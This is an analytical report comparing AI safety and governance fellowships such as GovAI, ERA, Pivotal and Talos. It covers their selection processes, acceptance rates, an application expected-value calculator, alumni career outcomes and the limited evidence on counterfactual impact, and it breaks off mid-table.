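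Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as good work. MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan each fellow writes during the programme. In *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, MATS compared these grades with the mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published anything. If people who have watched a fellow work for weeks can't agree on how good the work is, a half-hour interview beforehand is unlikely to predict it well.

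Selectors in older professions also struggle to predict longer-term results. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied graduates of American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. Application information such as grades and test scores didn't predict what kind of workplace the graduates ended up in or how much research they did there. These graduates had all passed a demanding selection process too, so the finding doesn't show that the programmes could have admitted people at random.

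ERA's form probably screens out people who know little about the subject or can't explain their reasoning reasonably well. We have much less reason to trust ERA's ranking of its best 80 candidates, and a different interviewer might well have chosen a different 31. ERA could compare its old scores with what its fellows went on to do, but one cohort wouldn't be enough. With 31 people, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.59. ERA would need several cohorts, all scored in the same way, to learn much about which questions are worth asking.

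## The Pivotal fellowship, and how selective the programmes are

Pivotal's research fellowship in London lasts nine weeks, making it the shortest of the three hosted programmes. Fellows receive £6,000 and senior fellows £8,000, and those who don't already live in London get another £2,000 towards housing. Pivotal also covers travel, weekday meals and computing costs, according to Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. An ordinary fellow therefore gets about £670 a week, or about £890 with the housing money, while GovAI and ERA both pay £1,000 a week.

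Fellows work in the shared office of the London Initiative for Safe AI. As at ERA, each fellow meets weekly with an outside mentor and gets regular help from a research manager. Most finish with a paper or a policy brief.

Pivotal used to choose its fellows first and then find each of them a mentor. Since its summer 2025 round, it has listed its mentors in advance, and people apply to one or more of them by name (Pivotal, 2025). A fellow can then start with a well-defined project, which matters in a programme this short. GovAI's fellows, by contrast, spend their first two weeks exploring. But an applicant's chances at Pivotal now depend partly on how many other people choose the same mentor.

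The main form should take most people less than an hour, and each mentor's section another 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted candidates record a short video interview, do a task for the mentor and then have a personal interview. For summer 2026, applications closed on 3 May, and Häberli and colleagues promised decisions by 22 May for a start on 29 June. Applicants don't wait long for a decision, but successful ones have only about five weeks to leave a job or arrange a visa, whereas GovAI makes its decisions about three months before the start.

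Pivotal takes fellows in AI governance, technical governance, technical AI safety, and the biological risks that AI might increase. It doesn't seem to have published how many work in each area. Mentors for the early 2026 round included Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, who covered how middle-sized powers should prepare for transformative AI, and Oscar Delaney, who wrote ERA's hiring retrospective and is now at IAPS, and who covered geopolitics. Mentors from Redwood Research and Google DeepMind offered purely technical projects. The 129 alumni Pivotal had in April 2026 are therefore not all recruits to AI governance.

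The fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, mostly because Pivotal began running two rounds a year. The average round grew only from 15 fellows to 19. Pivotal (2024) scheduled the first 2025 round for February to April, and the second ran from the end of June to the end of August. In 2026, one round ran from 9 February to 10 April, according to Harvard FAS Career Services, and another from 29 June to 28 August. Pivotal planned about 25 fellows for the later round. It also advertised a separate nine-week fellowship on defences against biological threats, starting that August.

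Many fellows stay much longer than nine weeks. Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding, mentoring and office space for strong projects. When it advertised the early 2026 round, about 70% of recent fellows had gone on to an extension. By April, it put the acceptance rate for extensions in its latest cohort at about 90%. ERA offers extensions only in select cases, according to its FAQ, and GovAI has far fewer scholar posts than fellows. For someone who needs more than a summer to change career, the likely extension may matter more than Pivotal's lower weekly pay.

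### A calculator for people wondering whether to apply

Pivotal worried that low acceptance rates were discouraging good candidates, so it published a calculator that treats an application as a bet. The examples that come with it fit this formula:

Expected value = *p* × (*F* + *I* − *C*) − *h* × *w* + £10

*p* is the chance of acceptance, *F* is what the fellowship is worth in money, and *I* is everything else the applicant expects to gain, such as contacts, experience and the chance to do good. *C* is the income they would give up. Applying takes *h* hours, and *w* is the value they put on an hour. The £10 is the value of what people learn by applying, for example by having to organise their research ideas.

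One example is an undergraduate who thinks the fellowship is a stretch and estimates a 2% chance of getting it. The fellowship would be worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other ways, but would replace £3,000 from part-time work, for a net gain of £12,500. A 2% chance of that is worth £250. Subtracting £80 for four hours at £20 an hour and adding the extra £10 makes the application worth £180.

The other example is a professional with a 10% chance of getting a place, who would give up £16,000 in salary for £7,500 in money and £10,000 in other benefits. The net gain would be £1,500, and a 10% chance of that is worth £150, which is less than the £180 value of three hours spent applying at £60 an hour. Applying would be worthwhile if it took two hours, or if the professional got a senior place, worth £9,500 in the example.

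| | Undergraduate | Professional, 3 hours | Professional, 2 hours | Professional, 3 hours, senior place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Net gain if accepted | £12,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 | £3,500 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 | £120 | £180 |
| Expected value | +£180 | −£20 | +£40 | +£180 |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.56% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The last row shows that whether applying is worthwhile depends on the applicant as well as the acceptance rate. The undergraduate should apply even with a chance of acceptance well below Pivotal's average, whereas the professional needs a chance about three times the average to justify a three-hour application for an ordinary place. Häberli and colleagues say the calculator made it clear how much applicants' time matters, and that they shortened Pivotal's application form as a result.

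The same reasoning applies to each additional mentor. Completing another mentor's section takes half an hour, which costs the undergraduate £10, so it is worth doing if it raises the chance of acceptance by at least 0.08 percentage points. The professional would need an increase of two percentage points.

The least reliable input is the intangible value, which Pivotal considers the largest part of the benefit for most people and very hard to estimate. Few people could say with confidence whether it was worth £8,000, £10,000 or £12,000 to them. If the professional put it at £12,000 instead of £10,000, the three-hour application would be worth £180. At £8,000, the professional would be better off keeping the job, and even certain acceptance would not justify the three hours.

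Pivotal also suggests that someone who thinks AI safety is the world's most pressing problem could value the good they would do at tens of thousands of pounds. This is too generous because the number of places is more or less fixed, so an extra applicant who gets in usually displaces someone who would also have done useful work. The altruistic part of the value should be only the difference between the good each would do, which may be small. Contacts and experience are a sounder reason to apply, since the fellow gets all of that benefit.

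### When the alternative is another application

One reader, who had found the low odds demotivating, thought the calculator made applying look too attractive because it counts the hours spent applying as lost leisure or paid work. Many people looking for a new career already send as many applications as they have the energy for, so an application to Pivotal replaces one to somewhere else, perhaps with better odds. Applicants also learn more from an application that leads to an interview than from a form rejection. Someone who concentrates on likelier options might get several offers at once and be able to compare them.

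Pivotal replied that most applicants aren't spending all their time on applications, and that people who hate applying can value their hours more highly. It thought the more important question was what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship, which takes more than a hundred times as many hours as the application. Nine weeks of full-time work is about 360 hours and the application takes two to four, so the ratio is about right.

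The reply is convincing for someone with a few free evenings. The reader's objection is fair for someone at the limit of their energy, but the formula can account for it by valuing an hour at whatever the next-best application would return. The undergraduate's four hours return £260 before costs, or £65 an hour. A five-hour traineeship application with a 10% chance of a £5,000 gain would return £100 an hour, so the undergraduate should apply for the traineeship first, and then to Pivotal if there is time.

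The reader also doubted that the average acceptance rate describes many real applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 35 places, an average rate of 3.5%. If 100 of them are strong and each have a 30% chance, they will fill about 30 places, leaving five for the other 900. The strong candidates then have nearly nine times the average chance, while everyone else has about 0.56%, the same as the undergraduate's break-even point. Pivotal accepts that people can't easily tell which group they are in, and warns against both false modesty and overconfidence.

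### Acceptance rates side by side

Pivotal estimated its acceptance rate at about 3.5% when it published the calculator, and later described a rate of around 3% as typical (Pivotal, 2026). It estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5% of applicants. At 3%, a round of 25 fellows would be chosen from a little over 800 applicants.

GovAI's rates come from the yearly totals in its annual report, and ERA's come from its 2022 and 2023 rounds. Talos has no official figure, so its row relies on Mason-Williams's recollection. The European Commission's Blue Book traineeship, a paid five-month programme for graduates who want to work in EU policy, is a useful benchmark. It receives around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, according to EU4Georgia's *EU's Blue Book Traineeship programme opens to graduates from vocational education*.

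| Programme and period | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2024 | 9,700 | About 36 | 0.37% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
| ERA, 2022 | From 650 people | 24 | 3.7% of people |
| ERA, 2023 | 631, from 556 people | 31 | 4.9% of applications, 5.6% of people |
| Pivotal, recent rounds | Not published | About 25 in summer 2026 | 3% to 3.5%, its own estimates |
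| Talos, spring 2025 | "Thousands", according to a fellow | 20 | 1% at most |
| Blue Book traineeship | About 36,000 a year | Nearly 2,000 | 5.6% |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. GovAI appears to be about ten times as selective as ERA was in 2023, and more than ten times as selective as the Commission. Some of that difference is probably real, since GovAI is well known, accepts people from anywhere and pays well.

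Part of the problem is that programmes count different things. Counting people instead of applications raises ERA's 2023 acceptance rate from 4.9% to 5.6%. The difference can be much larger when people apply to individual mentors. SPAR, an online research programme, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, but 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. If each application within a group had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 9% in the first group and 5% in the second. SPAR could therefore quote any figure from about 5% to 33% without misreporting. GovAI's total may also include applications for jobs.

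A shorter application form also lowers a programme's acceptance rate, even if the programme picks the same fellows, because more people apply. ERA's 2023 application took successful candidates nearly seven hours on average, which must have put off many people who were only mildly interested. Pivotal's form takes about an hour, so more such people will complete it.

The Blue Book acceptance rate depends on the Commission's rules. The scheme takes EU citizens and a limited number of others, and applicants need a degree and fluency in two EU languages. The Commission also removes a vacancy from its website once it has received the maximum number of applications (European Commission, *Selection process*). If the cap were 50 applications for one post, the acceptance rate for that post could not fall below 2%, however many people wanted it. A cap also favours people who apply early. The figure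 of 36,000 may predate this system, although the number of places has hardly changed. EU4Moldova's *Blue Book Traineeship programme* (2026) gives around 1,000 places for the October session, one of two each year.

All these rates also count places filled rather than offers made, so they can understate an applicant's chance of getting an offer. In late 2025 an applicant who blogs as yeedrag got offers from both ERA and Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, and chose Astra. ERA could then offer the place to someone else. If applicants declined a fifth of ERA's offers, it would need to make about 38 offers to fill 30 places, and an applicant's chance of an offer would be a quarter higher than the published rate.

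Someone who applies widely also has a better chance than any single programme's acceptance rate implies. With an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes, they would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. Real chances aren't independent, because the programmes look for similar people, so a few strong candidates get several offers while many others get none.

### What AI-written applications change

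Applications written by chatbots lower acceptance rates, but they do not make entry harder for serious candidates if selectors can recognise the weak ones. If half of GovAI's 18,000 applications in 2025 had no realistic chance, the acceptance rate for the rest would have been about 0.9% instead of 0.45%.

Even so, hopeless applications can't easily explain the whole gap between GovAI and the other programmes. About nine in ten of GovAI's applications would have to be hopeless for its acceptance rate among the rest to match ERA's 4.9% in 2023. That isn't impossible for a well-known programme with a short form, but it would be a very high share.

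Serious applicants are harmed more when selectors can't tell strong applications from polished but weak ones. Recruiters in AI safety have described CVs that match the job advert too closely to be believable, and candidates who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. Each weak application that reaches the next round takes the place of a better one. As the number of applications rises, selectors also have less time for each, so they are more likely to miss a good candidate who writes plainly.

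Programmes can respond with tests that are harder to hand over to a chatbot. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a recorded ERA interview in which candidates saw a question, had 30 seconds to think and then spoke for up to five minutes. Pivotal also asks for a video. These tests check that candidates can explain an idea themselves, but they favour people who think quickly and are comfortable speaking English, neither of which is essential for writing a good policy paper.

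### Is it getting harder to get in?

Whether GovAI became easier or harder to enter depends on which year's applications we compare its fellows with. Using applications from the same calendar year, the acceptance rate rose between 2024 and 2025 because the number of fellows more than doubled while applications nearly doubled, which suggests entry became slightly easier. But many fellows apply in the calendar year before they start. Using the previous year's applications, the 2025 fellows would be 0.84% of applications and the 100 or so planned for 2026 would be 0.56%, so entry would have become harder.

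The true acceptance rate is probably in between. If half of each year's fellows applied in the previous calendar year, and GovAI received about 20,000 applications in 2026, the rate was 0.58% for the 2025 fellows and 0.53% for the 2026 fellows. That is practically no change, given how rough the figures are.

Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed fairly constant over about two years because the number of places has grown along with interest. It thinks the very best applicants have probably become more exceptional, but the standard needed to get the last place has stayed roughly the same. Pivotal runs only one programme and wants more people to apply, but its guess is consistent with GovAI's figures.

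ERA may be an exception. yeedrag recalls that about 20% of applicants for the winter 2026 round reached the second stage, 3% reached the final interview and 1% got an offer. At that rate, ERA would have needed around 3,000 applicants to fill 30 places, five times as many as in 2023. The 20% figure matches ERA's own description of its process, but the 1% comes from one applicant's memory. ERA's form had also become much shorter, taking yeedrag two hours, so some of the extra applicants would not have finished the old one.

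Acceptance rates in older rounds don't show a steady decline either. ERA accepted a larger share of applicants in 2023 than in 2022, partly because it took more fellows than planned. A change in budget or office space can shift a programme's acceptance rate this much in a year, even if the quality of applicants stays the same.

### A long run of rejections

In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an applicant using the pseudonym Ávila describes applying for 18 jobs, internships and grants, mostly in AI safety, and getting none of them. The rejections included GovAI's summer fellowship, the ERA fellowship and a separate programme that ERA ran with the Krueger Lab. Ávila expected strong competition but was surprised to be rejected at the first stage so often, since most of the programmes were for people at the start of their careers. Ávila also recalls a GovAI representative saying that it was so competitive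 it was "probably not even worth applying". Pivotal, by contrast, encourages people to apply.

In a June 2024 update, Ávila reported roughly nine more rejections and three acceptances. That makes three successes in roughly 30 attempts, a higher success rate than at any single programme in the table. The update doesn't name the successful applications, so they may have been for less competitive openings. One person who replied had also sent almost 30 applications, including unsuccessful ones to GovAI and Open Philanthropy, before joining the research team at the charity Founders Pledge. This person suggested that others start somewhere less prestigious and reapply with more experience.

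yeedrag had a much better time, with offers from three of seven programmes, although it still took about 60 hours. MATS alone took 22 of them and ended in a rejection, while ERA took three and a half and ended in an offer. That was ERA's whole process, including two interviews, and yeedrag liked it best of all. Another programme accidentally revealed the names of everyone it had rejected in the same round. yeedrag already had a first-author paper and experience of testing AI systems for weaknesses, so this is an account of what a strong technical candidate can expect.

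Ávila asked organisations to make several changes, though without blaming the rejections on bad hiring practices. One was to keep the first stage short, because it makes little sense to demand hours of work from people when nine in ten will go no further. Pivotal's shorter form comes close to this, but ERA's essays take two hours. Ávila also wanted paid work tests (which GovAI has), earlier decisions, and the option of a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. Writing even one sentence to every rejected applicant would be a lot of work for GovAI, but it would be manageable for the much smaller number who reach an interview.

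The most disputed request was for programmes to say what kind of people they usually accept. Ávila had seen organisations announce that they had no degree requirements and then hire mostly people with PhDs. A commenter replied that publishing how many successful applicants had PhDs could mislead people, because a programme might give PhDs no weight and still accept many people who have them. Others thought that if people with PhDs did have better odds, applicants would still want to know.

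A cohort's make-up doesn't show who is more likely to be accepted unless the make-up of the applicants is also known. For example, two programmes could each receive 900 applications and accept 18 people, ten of whom have PhDs. If 100 of the first programme's applicants have PhDs, it accepts 10% of them and 1% of everyone else. If 500 of the second programme's applicants have PhDs, it accepts 2% of both groups. Someone without a PhD would then have twice the chance at the second programme, even though both cohorts include the same number of people with PhDs.

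Pivotal's advice on estimating your chances has the same weakness. It suggests looking at past fellows, and says that people with a similar profile to some of them probably have a considerably better chance than average. But applicants can see only the people who got in, and hundreds of others with the same profile may have been rejected. The programmes have the data to calculate acceptance rates by background, and publishing these rates would help applicants more than another list of fellows.

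## Where alumni work afterwards

Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) worked in roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. At the start of 2026, GovAI reported that about 60% of its alumni held a longer-term AI governance job a year after the fellowship. Most of the others were studying, in temporary roles or working in other fields.

ERA and Pivotal don't seem to have published a comparable figure. Pivotal's closest figure is that 70% to 90% of recent fellows got an extension, which is more funding from Pivotal, not a job.

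### Comparing Talos's 70% with GovAI's 60%

The two organisations count different jobs, so the gap of ten percentage points doesn't show that Talos fellows do better. A fellow who became a technical safety researcher would count towards Talos's figure but not GovAI's 60%, because GovAI puts alumni who work in other parts of AI safety among the remaining 40%. GovAI also excludes temporary roles, and Talos doesn't mention doing so.

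These definitions could easily account for the whole gap. If, a year after the fellowship, 10 of every 100 GovAI alumni were doing technical safety research and another 10 had temporary jobs in AI governance, GovAI's rate would be 80% under Talos's definition. GovAI hasn't published a breakdown of the 40%, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

GovAI checks every fellow at the same point after the fellowship, while Talos sets no time limit. A Talos fellow from 2022 had about three years to find a relevant job, but one from spring 2025 had only a few months. Talos's predecessor, Training for Good, thought career changes typically took at least 12 months to show up in its measure, according to Charity Entrepreneurship. Talos's figure could therefore rise as recent fellows find relevant jobs. Talos also doesn't explain whether it still counts someone who took an AI policy job in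 2023 and left a year later.

The one-year rule also excludes all 81 fellows from 2025 from GovAI's figure, since the first of them finished that spring, less than a year before GovAI wrote its report. The 60% must come from people who did the fellowship in 2024 or earlier, before GovAI more than doubled its intake and opened in Washington.

Talos's total is small enough that a few borderline cases matter. If Talos had classified eight jobs differently, its figure would also have been 60%. GovAI hasn't published how many alumni its percentage covers or how it treated people it couldn't trace.

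An outside count by Christopher Clay, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, produced a higher figure than either. It analysed 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, including these four, and found that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay warns that the figure is only a rough indication, because the analysis relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about which jobs counted as AI safety work.

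The 80% also leaves out alumni who don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, the 80% represents 40% of all alumni, and the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on where the other half work.

### The alumni ERA chose to list

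ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 fellows. ERA chose them because they are "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", so the list can't give a success rate, but it shows what kinds of employer hire ERA's alumni.

| Kind of employer | Alumni | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4 | UK AI Security Institute (3), US AI Safety Institute |
| Policy research and advocacy | 12 | GovAI (4), RAND (2), LawAI (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies, Future of Life Institute, IAPS, Rethink Priorities |
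| Technical AI safety organisations | 6 | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, Conjecture, Constellation, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Timaeus |
| Universities | 2 | Harvard, Mila |
| Other | 3 | Coefficient Giving, Entrepreneur First, Inference Magazine |

Seven of the 27 are at GovAI or the UK AI Security Institute. None is at an EU institution or a company that develops the most advanced models.

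Some of ERA's alumni entries are out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, but its profile of her on the same page gives her employer as Microsoft. Another alumnus is still listed at the US AI Safety Institute, which the American government renamed in 2025. ERA may also be counting another fellowship as a destination, because Iyngkarran Kumar's entry under GovAI may refer only to the winter fellowship in which he forecast the number of frontier models.

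ERA's 2023 profiles of six people from that summer's cohort and earlier ones gave a less polished picture. Only Kumar had a job lined up in AI safety, as a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute. Dennis was looking for work, and Catherine Brewer, a 2022 fellow, was returning to Oxford for the last year of a degree. A fellow who had studied protests against AI was writing up the results and was unsure about staying in the field. Another was finishing a master's and hoped to work on climate risk.

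The sixth, Sarah, was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to ERA. She worked on early warning of conflicts outside the EU, and her fellowship project had been about nuclear weapons. She is one of the few named alumni at an EU institution, but neither Talos nor GovAI would count that job.

Dennis, Brewer and Kumar all appear on ERA's current list. A count taken in autumn 2023 would have missed Dennis and Brewer, who was still studying a year after the fellowship, so even a one-year wait can be too short. But ERA said the six weren't a representative sample, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often alumni who start slowly do well later.

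### Which employers, and in which countries

Britain's AI Security Institute is the only government body that all four programmes name as a destination. It can pay more than usual civil service rates, which helps it compete for people with technical skills. The European Commission hires slowly and only from among EU citizens, and it is under pressure to balance all 27 nationalities, according to Transformer.

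Talos and GovAI both say that alumni work in EU government. By late 2024, Conrad was telling donors that Talos alumni had jobs at the AI Office. Neither organisation has publicly named anyone there, but this isn't strong evidence against their claims, since junior officials often have no public profile. Talos hasn't published how many of its alumni have joined the AI Office.

Think tank staff are much easier to find. Afek Shamir, who previously worked at the Tony Blair Institute, is an AI policy fellow at Pour Demain in Brussels, according to Tech Policy Press' *Afek Shamir*. Alejandro Tlaie Boria held research posts in information theory and neuroscience before becoming a Talos fellow. He then consulted independently for several Brussels think tanks on the AI Act's Code of Practice, according to *Alejandro Tlaie Boria*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration. One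 early Talos fellow co-founded a think tank that works with the UN, and others advised members of the European Parliament.

GovAI names more companies as employers of its alumni than the other programmes do. Its 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and it also lists OpenAI. Clay estimated that about 30 people across all nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A donor who wants to slow AI development may regard those jobs as a loss, but none of the four programmes publishes how many of its alumni hold them.

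Some alumni start their own organisations. GovAI alumni founded the Safe AI Forum, which arranges international talks on AI safety and has since employed at least one of GovAI's 2025 fellows. GovAI now offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 from partner funders, because it thinks the field has too few organisations to do all the useful work.

None of the programmes has published how many alumni stay in Europe. Of the 27 people on ERA's list, 11 work for employers with headquarters in Britain, 15 for American employers, one for a Canadian employer and none for an employer with headquarters in the EU. These figures may understate how many live in Europe, because several of the American organisations have European offices or allow remote work.

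Most Talos alumni with public profiles are in Brussels, as expected from a programme that prefers EU citizens and places them there. Some GovAI fellows have to leave Britain when their visa runs out at the end of the fellowship. The share of GovAI alumni working in Europe will probably fall further as more fellows do the programme in Washington. For a funder that mainly wants to staff European institutions, Talos's 58 alumni may be more useful than a larger number from GovAI.

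### Three careers

Claire Dennis came to ERA in summer 2023 from a master's in public affairs at Princeton. She had worked on climate policy and AI and represented the university at the COP27 climate conference. In Cambridge she studied what role the UN could play in governing AI, and she co-wrote a report with people from the Simon Institute and the UN University. She had only recently moved into AI, so she spent part of the eight weeks catching up on the field.

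Afterwards Dennis looked for jobs at the UN and in the American government while writing another paper on international governance. She then became a Research Scholar at GovAI, a one-year post. ERA says she led the "International Report on AI Safety" there. This seems to be a mistake if ERA means the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GovAI lists her as the first author of a paper on how countries could share the benefits of AI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

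Dennis took at least two jobs after ERA to reach a position that looks permanent. If GovAI's rule applied to ERA, she might not have counted as a success after a year, because a scholar's post is temporary, but she would count now. A single percentage also wouldn't show that she had hoped to work for a government or the UN and ended up at a company.

Francesco Tasin worked on AI and competition as a Talos fellow, then joined the European Policy Centre in Brussels as a programme assistant, according to the centre's *Francesco Tasin*. He studied psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford and wrote a thesis on the ethics of AI autonomy. He also worked with the Future Impact Group, an Oxford research programme, on AI's effects on productivity, political polarisation and poorer countries.

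The centre lists Francesco Tasin in its political economy programme, and his title there suggests a general junior job. The Tech Policy Press page *Francesco Tasin* adds that he is also an "AI Fellow" and works on cloud infrastructure and AI governance. Whether his role counts as "directly contributing" to AI policy depends on how he divides his time. Talos must have made many such decisions to reach its figure of 58, but it hasn't published the rules it used.

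Michael Bennett changed career much later, after ten years in political philosophy that ended with a lectureship at Nottingham Trent University. In 2025 he did a research fellowship with the online programme SPAR. The following winter he went to GovAI to study the political consequences of AI-driven job losses in Britain. Later in 2026 GovAI hired him as a research manager for its London fellowships, according to GovAI's *Michael Bennett*.

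Two fellowships in about a year led Bennett to a job training more fellows. GovAI's *Nicole Wong* describes a former Pivotal fellow who now helps to run the same GovAI programme. Someone who has recently changed career is well placed to coach others through it, but these jobs exist only while the fellowships keep growing or replacing staff. A programme that counts them as successes should publish them separately from jobs in policy and research.

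### Going from one fellowship to another

About a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship, and the share was higher at ERA, Pivotal and Talos.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after | Did either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
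| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

ERA's alumni were about twice as likely to do a fellowship afterwards as beforehand, so it seems many people use it as an early step. However, the 20.2% is only 17 people, and Talos's 19.4% is only 12. The percentages in the later column are probably also too low, since Clay included current participants, who haven't had time to do another fellowship.

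Clay found 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. These totals don't fit the rest of the data, because only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in the dataset had done any other fellowship, which is too few for nine moves between IAPS and GovAI. The totals are some evidence of which programmes share people, but not a reliable count of how many.

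Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, because none of the nine programmes is designed to be much more senior than the others. A reader who had studied MATS's cohorts disagreed, and compared fellows to students who try several internships before they graduate. About 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS.

The comparison with internships fits Zoe Tzifa-Kratira. She has two degrees in AI and wrote a thesis on how models develop and how they resist attacks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Zoe Tzifa-Kratira*. She gained experience of policy work in Brussels through Talos, then returned to testing models at ERA. Someone with that background could reasonably want to try both kinds of work before choosing, and neither programme could have offered both.

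Calvin Duff is harder to see as a trainee. He spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and led its reporting on national security trials in Hong Kong, according to IAPS. He then did a GovAI fellowship and became a senior fellow at IAPS. He may have needed time to learn about AI, or wanted contacts in Washington, but he already had more policy experience than most people who train fellows. A second short contract at that stage could mean suitable senior jobs were scarce.

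Clay's figures suggest that few alumni get stuck doing one fellowship after another. Only seven of the 331 people profiled had both an earlier and a later fellowship: three at GovAI, three at Talos, one at Pivotal and none at ERA. These numbers come from adding the people with an earlier fellowship to those with a later one, then subtracting those with either. The true total is probably higher because some people leave less prestigious fellowships off LinkedIn, but most people who do a second fellowship seem not to do a third.

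Pivotal's extensions complicate the comparison because the table doesn't count them as further fellowships. A fellow who stays for six more months gets as much additional time as someone who does two more fellowships elsewhere. If most Pivotal fellows who are offered an extension take it, nine weeks is probably too short for many people to change career. Some fellows may move between programmes for the same reason.

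Some jobs are also scarce, including GovAI's scholar posts, and the Commission is slow to fill its vacancies. A paid fellowship is a sensible way to spend the wait, but it uses a place that a newcomer could have had. Another of Clay's readers wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would do just as well with a grant. GovAI could find out by asking fellows who have already done another programme whether they had a job offer when they applied. If most had turned one down, they probably came for the training, but if most had looked for work without success, a grant or help with job applications might serve them better than another research project.

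## How much the fellowships change who enters the field

A programme that picks the best 3% of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose Pivotal chose 25 fellows as usual, paid them their stipends and then cancelled the fellowship. Many of the 25 would probably still be working on AI a year later, because they were able and determined enough to beat hundreds of other applicants. Funders need to know the fellowship's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what fellows go on to do and what the same people would have done without it. Talos's 70% and GovAI's 60% don't measure this, because they cover only people who took part.

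A reader of Talos Network's November 2025 appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got their jobs. This was the reader's biggest question, but it wasn't among the main uncertainties Talos listed at the end of the appeal. Even a fellow who would never have found the field without Talos adds little to it if a think tank hires them instead of an equally good candidate.

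Conrad had told donors a year earlier that many placements turn into jobs for people who might not otherwise have entered the field. This claim is relevant to donors, but Conrad gave no figure for it and didn't discuss who would have filled those jobs instead.

### What the programmes have measured

Hardly anyone in AI safety has published a serious attempt to measure counterfactual impact. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to the field, reviews the published results of 17 programmes, including Talos and ERA but not GovAI or Pivotal. None had published a comparison of its participants with non-participants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

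Some programmes ask their alumni what difference taking part made. At MATS, 46% of alumni answered such a survey, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure may overstate the programme's effect, because "possibly" includes people who think they would most likely have published anyway, and because alumni who got a lot out of the programme may have been more willing to reply.

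MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That may be true of many of them, but others may have been willing to work unpaid because they had no other way in. Their answers show that they could have managed without the money, but they may still have needed a mentor or the contacts.

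### The evaluation Talos promised

In late 2022, Talos's predecessor, Training for Good, announced an external review for the second half of 2023, a better method than a survey. It wanted the review partly to guard against reaching the conclusion it hoped for. It planned to estimate the good each fellow would do over a lifetime, subtract what they would have done without the fellowship, and take credit for only part of the difference. It would use the results to help decide whether to expand a programme, keep it the same size or close it. It said it would publish the review by default.

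Training for Good later scheduled the review for October 2023. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, the review now had the more specific aim of estimating how the EU Tech Policy Fellowship had changed fellows' careers, and donors would receive it in full. That December, Training for Good wrote that the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. The review was supposed to inform the decision about whether to run two cohorts a year instead of one, but Training for Good had already decided to do so because "initial indicators" suggested that the fellowship was highly effective.

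The evaluation got at least as far as a draft analysis in November 2023, which divided people from the 2022 round into fellows and a control group. The evaluator planned to compare how important the two groups' later jobs were, and to look for differences from before the fellowship that could explain any difference in their careers.

Neither Training for Good nor Talos seems to have published the results. Thomas-Walters found no impact report from Talos, and found the figure of 58 out of 83 alumni only in a donation appeal.

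The report may be missing for reasons other than bad findings. The 2022 round had only 12 fellows, too few for a precise answer, and Training for Good was splitting into two organisations when the report was due. Donors may also have seen a private version. Still, Talos would have had good reason to quote a favourable external review in its 2025 appeal, but it cited an employer survey instead. Even an inconclusive review would help other programmes learn how the evaluator chose the control group and what went wrong.

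### What each additional person might cost

The value of a donation depends heavily on the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway. Nobody knows this share for Talos, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Talos's 2026 budget of €2.5 million comes to €50,000 for each of its 50 or so fellows. If 70% enter the field and 30% would have entered anyway, the fellowship adds 20 people, at €125,000 each. If 50% would have entered anyway, it adds only 10, at €250,000 each. In general:

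Cost per added entrant = cost per fellow ÷ (share who enter − share who would have entered anyway)

| Share who would have entered anyway | Added entrants per 50 fellows | Cost of each at €50,000 per fellow | Cost of each at €21,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | €71,000 | €30,000 |
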